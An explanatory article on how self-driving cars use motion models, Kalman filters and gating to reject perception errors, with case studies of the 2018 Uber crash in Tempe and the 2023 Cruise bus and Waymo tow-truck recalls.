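# Using motion models and past observations to reject perception errors in self-driving cars

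## How a self-driving car combines new detections with what it already knew

A self-driving car measures its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that times the return of laser pulses). Software turns the measurements into a list of nearby road users with their positions and speeds. That list contains errors. The software may miss a cyclist, report a car that does not exist, or put a truck in the wrong lane.

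A self-driving car can catch some perception errors by checking new detections against earlier ones. Cars, cyclists and pedestrians can change speed and direction only so fast, so an object's position a moment ago limits where it can be now. Engineers express this limit as a motion model, a rule written by hand or learned from data for how an object's state (its position, speed and heading) can or probably will change in the next moment. When a new detection contradicts the motion model, the detection is often wrong. But sometimes the model is wrong because a driver has braked or swerved, and software that rejects the detection then discards a correct observation of a dangerous event.

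### From sensor data to a driving decision

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a safety proposal from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, divides the work of a self-driving car into sensing, planning and acting. A car about 20 m ahead of the ego vehicle, the usual name for the self-driving car under discussion, can illustrate how these stages handle an object.

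A neural network called the detector processes pixels, lidar points and radar echoes, and outputs a box around the car ahead with a confidence score. This output is called a detection, and it is based on sensor data from a single moment. A second program, the tracker, links detections of the same car over time into a track, which is a running estimate of the car's position, speed and heading. The planner uses tracks to decide whether to follow, brake or change lanes, because a single detection shows where the car is but usually little about where it is going. The controllers then carry out the decision. In Mobileye's implementation, the whole decision repeats every 100 milliseconds.

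Researchers call this arrangement tracking-by-detection. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking*, a survey by Yang, Shim and colleagues (2026), describes it as the dominant approach in the field. Besides the detector, a tracker of this kind has a motion model that predicts where each tracked object should be in the new frame, an association step that pairs these predictions with the new detections, and lifecycle rules that determine when a track begins and ends.

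### The errors a detector makes

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues sort sensing mistakes into four kinds. A missed detection, or false negative, is a real object that the detector does not report. A false detection, also called a false positive or ghost, is a reported object that does not exist. The third kind is a real object reported with the wrong position or speed. The fourth is a misreading of what an object means, such as the colour of a traffic light. Motion models can help with the first three kinds, but not with the colour of a light.

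Small position errors can matter as much as missed detections. In an example from the same paper, the ego vehicle is driving at 30 m/s with a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead. An error of 5 m is only about 3% of that distance, but it can make a stopped vehicle at the roadside appear to be in the ego vehicle's lane, or the reverse. A stopped vehicle in the lane requires immediate braking at 3 m/s² or more, while one at the roadside requires no strong braking.

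How long an error lasts matters too. A transient error affects one or a few frames. If the detector misses a slower vehicle 100 m ahead and picks it up 100 milliseconds later, the passengers will not notice, according to a Mobileye paper. A persistent error repeats in the same way frame after frame. Suppose a detector misses a certain kind of pedestrian in one frame out of a hundred. If misses were independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in three frames in a row would be one in a million. But successive frames are nearly identical, so whatever caused the first miss, such as a low sun or an unusual coat, is usually still there in the next frame.

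A tracker can easily discount a false detection that appears in only one frame, because no earlier observations support it. Comparison with the past is less useful when a false detection stays in the same spot for two seconds, because it then fits the motion of a parked car perfectly.

### The Kalman filter

The standard tool for combining a prediction with a measurement is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. Chiani, Petris and Win (2026) derive it as a least-squares problem in *A simple derivation of the Kalman filter*. The filter finds the estimate of the object's present state that best fits both the prediction and the new measurement, giving less weight to whichever is more uncertain.

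The filter alternates between two steps. The predict step uses the motion model to move the old estimate forward in time, and increases its uncertainty because the object may have moved in a way the model does not include. The result is the dynamical prior, the estimate of the object's current state before the new detection comes in. The update step moves the prior part of the way towards the new detection and reduces the uncertainty.

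The formulas are short in one dimension. USAFA ECE's *Scalar Kalman Filter*, a teaching page from the US Air Force Academy, gives them for a train on a straight track. Let x be the estimated position, P the variance of its error (the square of the standard deviation), v the assumed speed and Δt the time since the last step. Q is the process noise, the rate at which unmodelled motion adds uncertainty, and R is the variance of the sensor's error. A minus sign marks a value before the update.

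Predict:

x⁻ = x + v·Δt

P⁻ = P + Q·Δt

Update with a measurement z:

K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R)

x = x⁻ + K·(z − x⁻)

P = (1 − K)·P⁻

The innovation is the difference z − x⁻ between the measurement z and the prediction x⁻. The Kalman gain K is the fraction of the innovation that is added to the prediction to get the new estimate.

Suppose the predict step puts the car ahead at 20.0 m with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and the detector's error has a standard deviation of 0.4 m. Then the predicted variance P⁻ is 0.09 m², the detector variance R is 0.16 m², and the Kalman gain K is 0.09/0.25, or 0.36. A detection at 20.5 m moves the estimate by 0.36 × 0.5 m, to 20.18 m, and the standard deviation falls from 0.3 m to 0.24 m.

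Without a detection, only the predict step runs and P keeps growing, so the gain depends on recent history. In the Academy's demonstration, a position fix with a 30 m error arrives every 10 seconds. The gain starts close to 1 because the initial estimate is so poor that almost any measurement improves on it, then settles at around 0.6 after two or three updates.

A tracker also needs to know how fast road users are moving. Many sensors do not measure speed directly, but a Kalman filter can infer it from positions alone. Chiani and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves along a line at about 4 m/s while a sensor reports its position every half second. The filter first predicts a position of 2.0 m, but the sensor measures 1.8 m, so the filter lowers its speed estimate slightly, to 3.92 m/s. The next measurement is 4.3 m, about half a metre beyond the prediction of 3.77 m, so the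 filter raises the estimate to 4.66 m/s. In that second update, each metre of difference between measurement and prediction adds 1.375 m/s to the speed estimate, so a false or misplaced detection produces a wrong speed, which then distorts later predictions.

Engineers mostly tune Q and R by trial and error. If Q is too small, the filter responds slowly to real changes and its estimate can drift away from the object. If Q is far too large, the estimate jumps with every noisy measurement.

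### Constant velocity, and constant turn rate and acceleration

The formulas above assume that the object keeps its speed. In two dimensions, the constant-velocity model also assumes that the object keeps its direction, so it continues in a straight line. A more detailed model assumes constant turn rate and acceleration. Its state includes the heading θ, the speed v, the acceleration a and the turn rate ω. After a time Δt, the speed is v + a·Δt and the heading is θ + ω·Δt. With zero acceleration, the path is an arc of a circle with radius v/ω. This suits cars, because a car drives in a circle when its steering wheel is held still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use circular paths for vehicles on roads without clear lanes. For pedestrians, who can turn on the spot, they instead limit how fast the heading can change.

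A car travelling at 8 m/s and turning at 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) per second follows a circle with a 20 m radius. A constant-velocity model's prediction of its position is off by less than 2 cm after a tenth of a second and by 1.6 m after one second.

That second figure largely explains why such a crude model is still used. With ten detections a second, nothing on the road strays far from a straight line between one detection and the next, and each update corrects the estimate before errors build up. Errors start to accumulate when detections stop arriving or the tracker rejects them.

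The constant-velocity assumption is still common in 2026. Yang and colleagues call it the typical assumption in the Kalman filters they survey. Xu, Hedemalm and colleagues (2026), in *Radar-Informed 3D Multi-Object Tracking under Adverse Conditions*, use it for cars, trucks and pedestrians up to 150 m away. Ma, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient 3D Multi-Camera Multi-Object Tracking and Pose Estimation*, use it for people filmed by several cameras, and note that it is popular when the frame rate is fairly high. NVIDIA's *Foundation4D* (2026), a large neural network that reconstructs driving scenes from video, also passes its detections to a Kalman filter to form tracks. However, it runs offline on recorded clips and can use later frames to correct earlier ones. These are all research systems, so they are weak evidence of what any one company runs on the road.

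One alternative, *IMM-MOT* (2025), runs several motion models for each object because the same car moves differently at different stages of its journey. Another, *CDKF-Track* (2026), is among the methods that learn the dynamics from data.

A wrong motion model does not show up in the filter's own uncertainty estimate, P. In the Academy's demonstration, the user can set the assumed speed to 15 m/s while the train travels at 20 m/s. The estimate then falls behind between measurements and jumps forward at each one, but the uncertainty bounds stay as tight as before. P depends on Q, R and the timing of the measurements, not on the size of the actual errors, so a planner that treats a small P as proof of accuracy can end up relying on a badly wrong estimate.

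### The gate

Before the update step, the tracker must determine which detection, if any, belongs to each track. It usually starts by ruling out implausible pairs with a gate, which is a threshold on the distance between a detection and the track's predicted state. The tracker does not match a detection to a track if that distance exceeds the threshold.

Distance in metres makes a poor measure, because a one-metre surprise means little when the prediction is vague and a great deal when it is precise. The usual remedy is to divide by the expected spread. In one dimension the squared normalised distance is

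d² = (z − x⁻)² / (P⁻ + R)

and for several dimensions at once the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the matrix version, the squared Mahalanobis distance. If the motion model and the noise figures are right, and the errors follow the usual bell curve, d² follows a known distribution, the chi-square distribution. The designer picks the share of true detections to keep and reads the threshold from a table. For one dimension and 99%, Palomar College's *Critical Values for Chi-Square (Table)* gives 6.635. The textbook treats 99% as a wide, conservative gate.

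The predicted position of the car ahead is 20.0 m, and the combined standard deviation is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 m. The gate accepts detections between about 18.7 m and 21.3 m. A detection at 21.2 m is 2.4 standard deviations from the prediction, so it scores 2.4² = 5.76 and passes. A detection at 22.0 m is four standard deviations away, so it scores 16 and fails.

Even when every assumption holds, a 99% gate rejects one true detection in a hundred. At ten detections a second, that is one every ten seconds for each object. Each rejection does little harm, because the next detection will probably pass.

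Suppose the car ahead brakes at 7 m/s², an emergency stop, during one second in which the ego vehicle has no detection of it, perhaps because a van blocked the view. The car travels ½ × 7 × 1², or 3.5 m, less than the constant-velocity model predicts, so it is at 16.5 m instead of 20.0 m. If the gate has not widened in the meantime, the first detection after the gap is seven standard deviations from the prediction and scores 49. The gate rejects this detection even though it is correct, and its score is far worse than that of the doubtful report at 22.0 m. It is also the most urgent information available, since the car is closer than expected and 7 m/s slower.

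Rejecting one detection makes rejecting the next more likely. Without an accepted detection, the filter keeps predicting the car's position from its old speed. If the car keeps braking, the gap between its predicted and actual positions grows with the square of the time, reaching 14 m after two seconds, while the standard deviation in the one-dimensional filter above grows only with the square root of the time.

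A properly maintained gate widens after gaps in the measurements. *Lightweight 3D LiDAR-Based UAV Tracking* (2026) describes a drone-tracking system that does this, with a gate that stays tight while the estimate is good. While no measurement passes the gate, the filter only predicts. After a set number of consecutive misses, the tracker discards the old estimate and restarts from the next valid measurement, which limits how long a wrong extrapolation can continue.

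The combined standard deviation would have to reach about 1.36 m for the braking car's detection at 16.5 m to pass. At that value, the detection at 22.0 m would score only 2.2 and also pass easily. A gate wide enough to accept hard braking therefore also accepts many ghosts, and no threshold solves this problem.

Engineers often adjust Q and R by checking whether the innovations are as large as the theory predicts. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) analyses what happens when they do this check after gating. The gate has already removed the large innovations, so the remaining ones need not follow the chi-square reference. In the example, no accepted detection can score above 6.635, however bad the motion model is. An engineer who looked only at accepted detections could wrongly conclude that the filter was too cautious and tighten it.

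### What to do with a detection that does not fit

A tracker can respond to a mismatch in three ways.

When a detection conflicts with the predicted motion, a self-driving car can discard the detection and keep the prediction. This takes little computation, and it is the right choice for a false detection that lasts one frame. In the tracker of Ma and colleagues, an object with no matching detection keeps its predicted state. However, a discarded detection can still create a new object, because under the rules that Yang and colleagues set out, a confident detection that matches no track starts a new one. A braking car can therefore end up with two tracks, an old one that continues at the old speed and a new one with no history. If the tracker assumes that new objects have zero speed, as Ma and colleagues do for people, the new track also starts with the wrong motion.

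The software can keep both hypotheses: either the car carried on and the detection is false, or the car braked and the detection is true. Later frames will usually show which is correct, and until then the planner can prepare for the more dangerous possibility. However, tracking many hypotheses takes a lot of computation. If one doubtful detection per frame splits every hypothesis in two, ten frames produce 1,024 of them unless the software prunes the list. Ma and colleagues say this computing load is the obstacle to running earlier filters of this kind in real time. Their own method is fast because it keeps only the single best assignment for each camera.

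The self-driving car can also widen its estimate until it covers both the prediction and the new detection. For the braking car, the position could then be anywhere from 16.5 m to a little over 20 m, and the speed anywhere from the old value to 7 m/s below it. This avoids discarding the true state, but the planner has a less precise estimate and must leave more room. The wider gate also lets in more false detections and more detections that belong to neighbouring objects. The most extreme version of this approach uses the reachable set, which contains every state the object could be in under stated limits on its motion.

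### Why a missed object and a ghost do not cost the same

The choice between these responses depends on how much harm each mistake could do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish a safety-critical miss, where the system takes a dangerous situation for a harmless one, from a safety-critical ghost, where it takes a harmless situation for a dangerous one. After a miss, the ego vehicle does not respond to the danger, and at 30 m/s it travels 3 m in every 100 milliseconds of delay. A ghost leads to needless braking, which is dangerous mainly when the ego vehicle is going fast, brakes hard and has another car close behind. At low speed, it causes little more than a jolt.

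A car should not brake for everything it detects, because braking for a ghost, an object that isn't there, can cause a rear-end collision on a motorway. Mobileye's paper sets the same limit for ghosts and missed dangers, one per billion hours of driving. To meet it, the paper proposes using three independently built sensing systems and treating a situation as safe if at least two of them classify it as safe. If each system errs with probability p and the errors are close to independent, the chance of a wrong majority is on the order of p². The drawback is that two mistaken systems can outvote one that correctly reports a danger.

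A tracker's rules for starting and dropping tracks involve the same trade-off between rejecting ghosts and keeping real objects. Yang and colleagues describe the common rules. Many trackers require a higher confidence score to start a track than to continue one, and they treat a new track as unconfirmed until it has lasted a minimum number of frames. Both rules suppress ghosts but also delay the tracker's acceptance of real objects. With a minimum of three frames at ten frames a second, a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van remains unconfirmed for 0.2 seconds after the first detection, during which an ego vehicle at 15 m/s travels 3 m. *IMM-MOT* criticises strict score thresholds because they delete real objects along with false ones. Trackers also drop an object after a maximum number of frames without a detection. A high maximum preserves a pedestrian's track through a brief occlusion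 but also keeps ghosts for longer.

Changing a threshold mostly trades missed objects for false ones or vice versa, but additional evidence can reduce both. A motion model helps find that evidence by predicting where an object should be. When a track has no matching detection, Xu and colleagues search the raw radar data inside the predicted box for echoes that move at about the predicted speed. If there are enough echoes, the tracker counts the object as present and updates its speed from the radar. Their complete system also changes how detections and tracks are paired. On a dataset of truck drives with much bad weather and many distant objects, it reduced missed objects from 32,378 to 24,906 compared with the tracker it builds on. False objects fell less, from 13,026 to 12,257. A simpler tracker in the same comparison produced only 8,467 false objects but missed about 2,000 more real ones.

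## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: a system that discarded an object's history

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own sensors and driving software. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

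The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m (350 ft) away, and the software tracked her until the crash. But it never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

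### Classes, goals and tracking history

Uber's software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history, meaning the places where the system had already detected it, and a goal based on its class and location. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane was generally assigned the goal of driving along that lane.

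When an object's class changed, the software stopped considering its tracking history. It predicted the object's path from the new goal alone until it had built up a new history from detections under the new class. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as static and counted it as a possible obstacle only if it was already directly in the car's path.

The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still use their observed velocity to predict that they would cross the road, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

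Position is usually better evidence of an object's identity than class. A sudden change from "vehicle" to "bicycle" can be a sign that the tracker has attached a detection to the wrong track, which is a possible reason to discard the history. But a person walking at 1.7 m/s moves only 17 cm in a tenth of a second, so an ordinary gate would have matched Herzberg's new detections to her old track whatever their class. Trackers also lose objects after repeated missed detections, but Uber's system kept detecting her.

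### The last 5.6 seconds

North Mill Avenue had two through lanes at the crash site, with two left-turn lanes forming beside the median. The Volvo was in the right through lane at about 20 m/s (45 mph). Herzberg was walking from the median, on the car's left, towards the right side of the road.

The first three columns below follow the NTSB's timeline. The last column reconstructs what a constant-velocity track would have shown if the software had kept the pedestrian's history. According to the NTSB, 3.9 seconds before impact she had just entered the left through lane, which was 4.1 m wide. *Death By Uber 1*, Marc Green's human-factors analysis of the crash, cites a police measurement that puts the impact 2.5 m into the Volvo's lane. She therefore walked about 6.6 m in 3.9 seconds, or 1.7 m/s. Green estimates 1.9 m/s because he assumes that the turn lanes were as wide as the through lanes.

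| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | What a retained history would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | First detection, 7.1 m from the Volvo's lane |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static | 6.4 m from the lane, with a radar speed estimate from 0.4 s earlier |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | 4.7 m from the lane, having moved 2.4 m towards it |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | 4.1 m from the lane, due to enter it in 2.4 s |
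| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Static after each change, otherwise along the left through lane | Approaching steadily, from 4.0 m to 2.1 m away |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | 2.0 m from the lane, due to enter it in 1.2 s |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | 1.8 m from the lane, due to enter it in 1.1 s |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the Volvo's path | At the edge of the lane and still moving into it |
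| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane, fully in its path | 0.4 m inside the lane |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane, fully in its path | 2.1 m inside the lane |
| 0 | | | Impact, 2.5 m inside the lane |

The system reported no sensor failures during the trip. Radar detected Herzberg first and estimated her speed. When lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object whose velocity it could not determine. Both sensors detected her before she became visible in the forward camera's video, about 2 seconds before impact.

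If the system had kept the object's history, it could have made a useful forecast 3.9 seconds before impact. The Volvo was then 74 m (243 ft) from the point of impact, a distance it would cover in 3.7 seconds at its current speed. In that time, Herzberg would walk 6.3 m at 1.7 m/s, which would take her across the left through lane and 2.2 m into the Volvo's lane, close to its centre. At Green's higher speed, she would be 3.0 m into the lane. Stopping in 74 m from 20 m/s requires a steady deceleration of 20²/(2 × 74), or 2.7 m/s², and Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s².

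This forecast would have been uncertain. Suppose that lidar gave ten positions a second from 5.2 seconds before impact, each with an independent error of 0.4 m. A straight line fitted to the positions available at 3.9 seconds before impact would predict Herzberg's place in the lane with a standard deviation of about 1.2 m. That would be a reason to slow down but hardly to make an emergency stop, especially as she might still have paused to let the car pass. By 2.6 seconds before impact, the standard deviation would have fallen to about 0.4 m. The Volvo was then about 50 m away and could still have stopped by braking at about 5 m/s², even with Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up.

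The loss of history does not explain every wrong prediction. The NTSB's table lists only changes, so Herzberg's class apparently stayed "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. During that time she moved nearly 2 m towards the Volvo's lane, which gave the software about a second of new history, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left through lane. The assumed goal seems to have outweighed the observed motion, so keeping the full history might not have been enough without a change to the goals. The NTSB blames the wrong predictions on the discarded history, the lack of a correct class, and the lack of any goal for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

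At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software changed the pedestrian's class to "other" and again treated her as static. She was partly in the Volvo's lane, so the software planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that plan no longer worked, and the software detected an emergency for the first time.

### Action suppression

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk (rate of change of deceleration) above 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The software did not alert the operator when the second began.

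Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. If the danger remained after that second, the software braked up to its limits, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

Action suppression began 1.2 seconds before impact, when the Volvo was about 22 m from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph. The car covered about 19 m of that distance before suppression ended. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed only because its route included a right turn at the next intersection.

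Removing the one-second delay would not have prevented the crash if Uber's other limits had stayed in place. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds were available. In that time, the car would have slowed by about 8 mph and hit at roughly 35 mph. The Volvo could brake harder than those limits allowed. Police measured an average deceleration of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², at the site, enough to stop from 43 mph in about 21 m. Because brakes need a moment to reach full force, the car would probably still not have stopped in time, but it would have been going much more slowly.

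The NTSB accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable in a system that is still in development and produces false alarms. It objected to combining the delay with a rule against braking when braking could only reduce the severity of a crash.

### Confirming a hazard from past observations

During action suppression, the software tested an alarm by waiting for new evidence. It could have confirmed the hazard without waiting by checking past observations. With such a check, the car could brake hard at once if an object had appeared in many successive frames and its positions formed a smooth path into the car's lane. When the software recognised the emergency, lidar had been detecting Herzberg for 4 seconds. At ten detections a second, that is about 40 positions, all consistent with a person walking steadily across the road.

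This check would still accept persistent ghosts, and it would reject pedestrians who had just come into view. A long, consistent history is therefore a good reason to skip the delay, but a system shouldn't ignore an object just because its history is short. Past motion can also mislead when an object starts moving differently, as the Cruise bus and Waymo tow-truck collisions show.

*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) uses the Tempe crash as an example and describes a formal requirement that an object's class must not change between frames. A looser version requires the correct class in at least four out of five frames. Tests like these would have exposed the fault in Uber's software during development, but they would not have predicted where Herzberg was going.

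Unstable classes remain a problem. The roadside system in *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) classified 47 of 48 tracked objects correctly, judged by the class each had for most of its track, but an object's class could still change as the system's estimate of its size grew. The paper suggests using more memory to favour an object's most probable class. In Tempe, this could have stopped the system from repeatedly discarding the object's history, but the most probable class would have been "vehicle" or "bicycle", and the system would have assigned it the goal of travelling along the lane. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that a Cruise robotaxi also classified and tracked a pedestrian only intermittently in the last two seconds before a collision in October 2023.

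### Uber's changes and its simulation

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The revised software keeps an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, and it can assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who is not at a crosswalk.

Uber also removed action suppression and allowed the car to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the severity of a crash. It raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, which cut the time to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s² from 1.4 seconds to 0.35 seconds. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not caused more hard braking since these changes. This is limited evidence about the original operation at 45 mph, because the car was now driving a single short loop at much lower speeds.

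Uber then ran a September 2018 version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. According to Uber's account in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the new software detected Herzberg and correctly classified her as a pedestrian when she was 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. Uber said the software predicted that she would cross into the Volvo's path and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before that time, which would have prevented the crash.

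The simulation does not show how much of this improvement came from keeping the history, because the new version included other changes and classified Herzberg correctly from an early stage. The simulation therefore did not test what would happen if her classification kept changing but the software kept her history. Running the old classifier with only the history rule changed would have been more informative.

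### The operator, the company and the missing safeguards

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was visually distracted by her personal phone throughout the trip. According to records, the phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had placed the phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before the crash.

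The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. It acknowledged that even an attentive driver might have missed her at first because the car was still leaving a curve. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact, and a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point could have stopped in time.

Green disputes how much blame the operator deserves. He reports her statement that she was only listening to the show and was watching a work phone. In *Death By Uber Part 2*, he argues that many ordinary drivers could not have avoided the crash, because a pedestrian approaching from the side at night becomes conspicuous only in the last second. He shows that with the NTSB's sight distance of 350 ft, the police method gives a driver about one second to respond. But he considers that method unreliable, so the figure undermines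 the police finding more than it establishes how long a driver really had. In *Death By Uber 4*, he adds that naming the operator as the probable cause contradicts the NTSB's own analysis of how automation reduces vigilance.

The NTSB also based much of its criticism of Uber on that analysis. People monitor reliable automation poorly, and the operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It recorded its operators on camera but rarely reviewed the recordings. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all of them to a poor safety culture. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* notes that Uber's self-driving group had a technical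 system safety team, but no formal safety plan and no separate operational safety division or safety manager.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking activated 1.4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision in 17 cases, often by slowing the car enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, found on a closed course that a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy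 pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

The NTSB's remaining contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing. According to *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled a civil case with Herzberg's family. The NTSB nevertheless held that Uber should have anticipated that its software would have difficulty with pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, and its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

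## The Cruise bus and Waymo tow-truck collisions: when the motion model was wrong

In Tempe, Uber's software kept discarding what its sensors had already recorded. In 2023, robotaxis from Cruise and Waymo had a different problem. They ran into vehicles ahead of them because their software wrongly predicted how those vehicles would move. Nobody was hurt in these collisions.

Both companies reported the faults as recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. No car had to go back to a workshop, and each company had already updated its whole fleet before it filed, so the filings mainly served to record the faults.

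### The articulated bus in San Francisco

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car came up behind a city bus that was pulling out from a stop. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software at first perceived both sections. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section blocked the view of the front section, and shortly afterwards the bus slowed down. Based on its prediction of what the hidden front section would do, the software wrongly determined that the bus was still moving forward, and the car braked too late.

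The filing lists three conditions for the fault. The software first had to perceive both sections of the bus. The bus then had to manoeuvre so that its rear section completely hid the front. Within a few seconds of that, the bus had to slow down near the car.

The first condition suggests that remembering the front section made the car's estimate worse. A car that had never seen the front section would presumably have treated the rear as a separate vehicle and braked when the rear slowed. In *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, a blog post about the collision, Cruise says the car reacted to the predicted actions of the front section instead of the actual actions of the rear.

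The car hit the bus at about 10 mph (4.5 m/s) and damaged its own front fender. If the bus had stopped by then, a car braking at 6 m/s² would have needed another 1.7 m to avoid it. At an approach speed of 25 mph, braking 0.15 seconds earlier would have provided that distance. With gentler braking at 3 m/s², the car would have needed another 3.3 m, or 0.3 seconds. Cruise did not publish the car's approach speed or how hard it braked, so the car may have needed more time than this, but braking slightly earlier might have prevented the collision.

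Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release on 12 January 2023. It released a fix to all vehicles on 25 March, two days after the collision, and filed the recall, which covered 300 vehicles, on 3 April. Cruise said that its cars encountered such buses every day, and that in simulation similar collisions were extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions. It also said that its cars had driven over a million miles without a driver and had no other collision of this kind. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the cars had used the faulty software for only the ten weeks before the collision.

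### The towed pickup in Phoenix

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was towing a pickup truck backwards, straight along a centre turn lane. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane on the right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck did not stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car was carrying passengers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes both collisions as between vehicles travelling in the same direction at low relative speeds.

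The pickup sat at an angle because its wheels were turned. A tow truck pulling a pickup backwards normally lifts the pickup's rear wheels, while the front wheels, which steer, roll along the road at the back of the combination. According to Waymo, this rearmost axle had "a significant steer angle". Wheels roll in the direction they point, so on a straight road the pickup swings out until its turned wheels line up with the road, and stays at that angle. If the wheels are turned by 20 degrees and are 4 m behind the point where the tow truck holds the pickup, the pickup travels at 20 degrees to the road, with its wheels 4 × sin 20°, or 1.4 m, to one side of the tow truck's path.

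Most motion models for cars, including the constant turn rate and acceleration model, assume that a car travels in the direction it faces. This works well for a car under its own power, and it lets a tracker predict where a car is about to go from a single view of its shape. The assumption failed for the towed pickup, which faced backwards. Even a model that allowed for reversing would have had the pickup's direction of travel wrong by 20 degrees.

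That error matters because the pickup's raised end was in the turning lane and its trailing end was in the Waymo car's lane, so a line along its body pointed forwards and to the left. If the pickup had moved along that line at 10 m/s, it would have shifted left by 3.4 m in one second and mostly cleared the Waymo car's lane, but it did not move left at all.

Waymo updated its software between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024, and in February it filed a recall covering 444 vehicles. It called the chance of meeting such a combination of vehicles exceptionally low. That may well be true, but it is little evidence of how the old software would have handled the next one. Both collisions involved the same tow truck and happened within minutes of each other, and in the filing Waymo mentions none of its cars passing a pickup in this position safely. Waymo's fault required an unusual vehicle, whereas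 Cruise's required unusual timing around a common one.

### What the companies disclosed and what remains inference

Cruise and Waymo both entered "NR", for "not reported", in the field for the cause of the defect on NHTSA's recall form. Neither filing describes the algorithm or what the update changed. The evidence that the updates worked comes from the companies' own tests.

Cruise disclosed more than Waymo. It said its software predicted the motion of the bus's rear section from the predicted path of the hidden front section, and gave that prediction more weight than the rear's actual motion. It did not say whether the tracker measured the rear's speed correctly and the planner ignored it, or whether the assumption about the front had already distorted the speed estimate. The filing says the software determined that the bus "was continuing to move forward". This wording fits a distorted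 speed estimate slightly better, because it describes the bus's present motion as well as its future motion.

In its filing, Waymo says only that the software may have "incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle". Its blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes this to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, but does not say where the software predicted the pickup would go. The software may have predicted that the pickup would move along the line of its body, as in the example above, or it may have treated the pickup as a trailer, which swings out in a turn and then falls back into line. The filing describes the pickup as "persistently not tracking behind" the tow truck, which suggests the trailer explanation. Under either prediction, the pickup would have left the Waymo car's lane. The software could also have mistaken the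 backward-facing pickup for an oncoming vehicle, but this seems less likely because it should have made the car brake.

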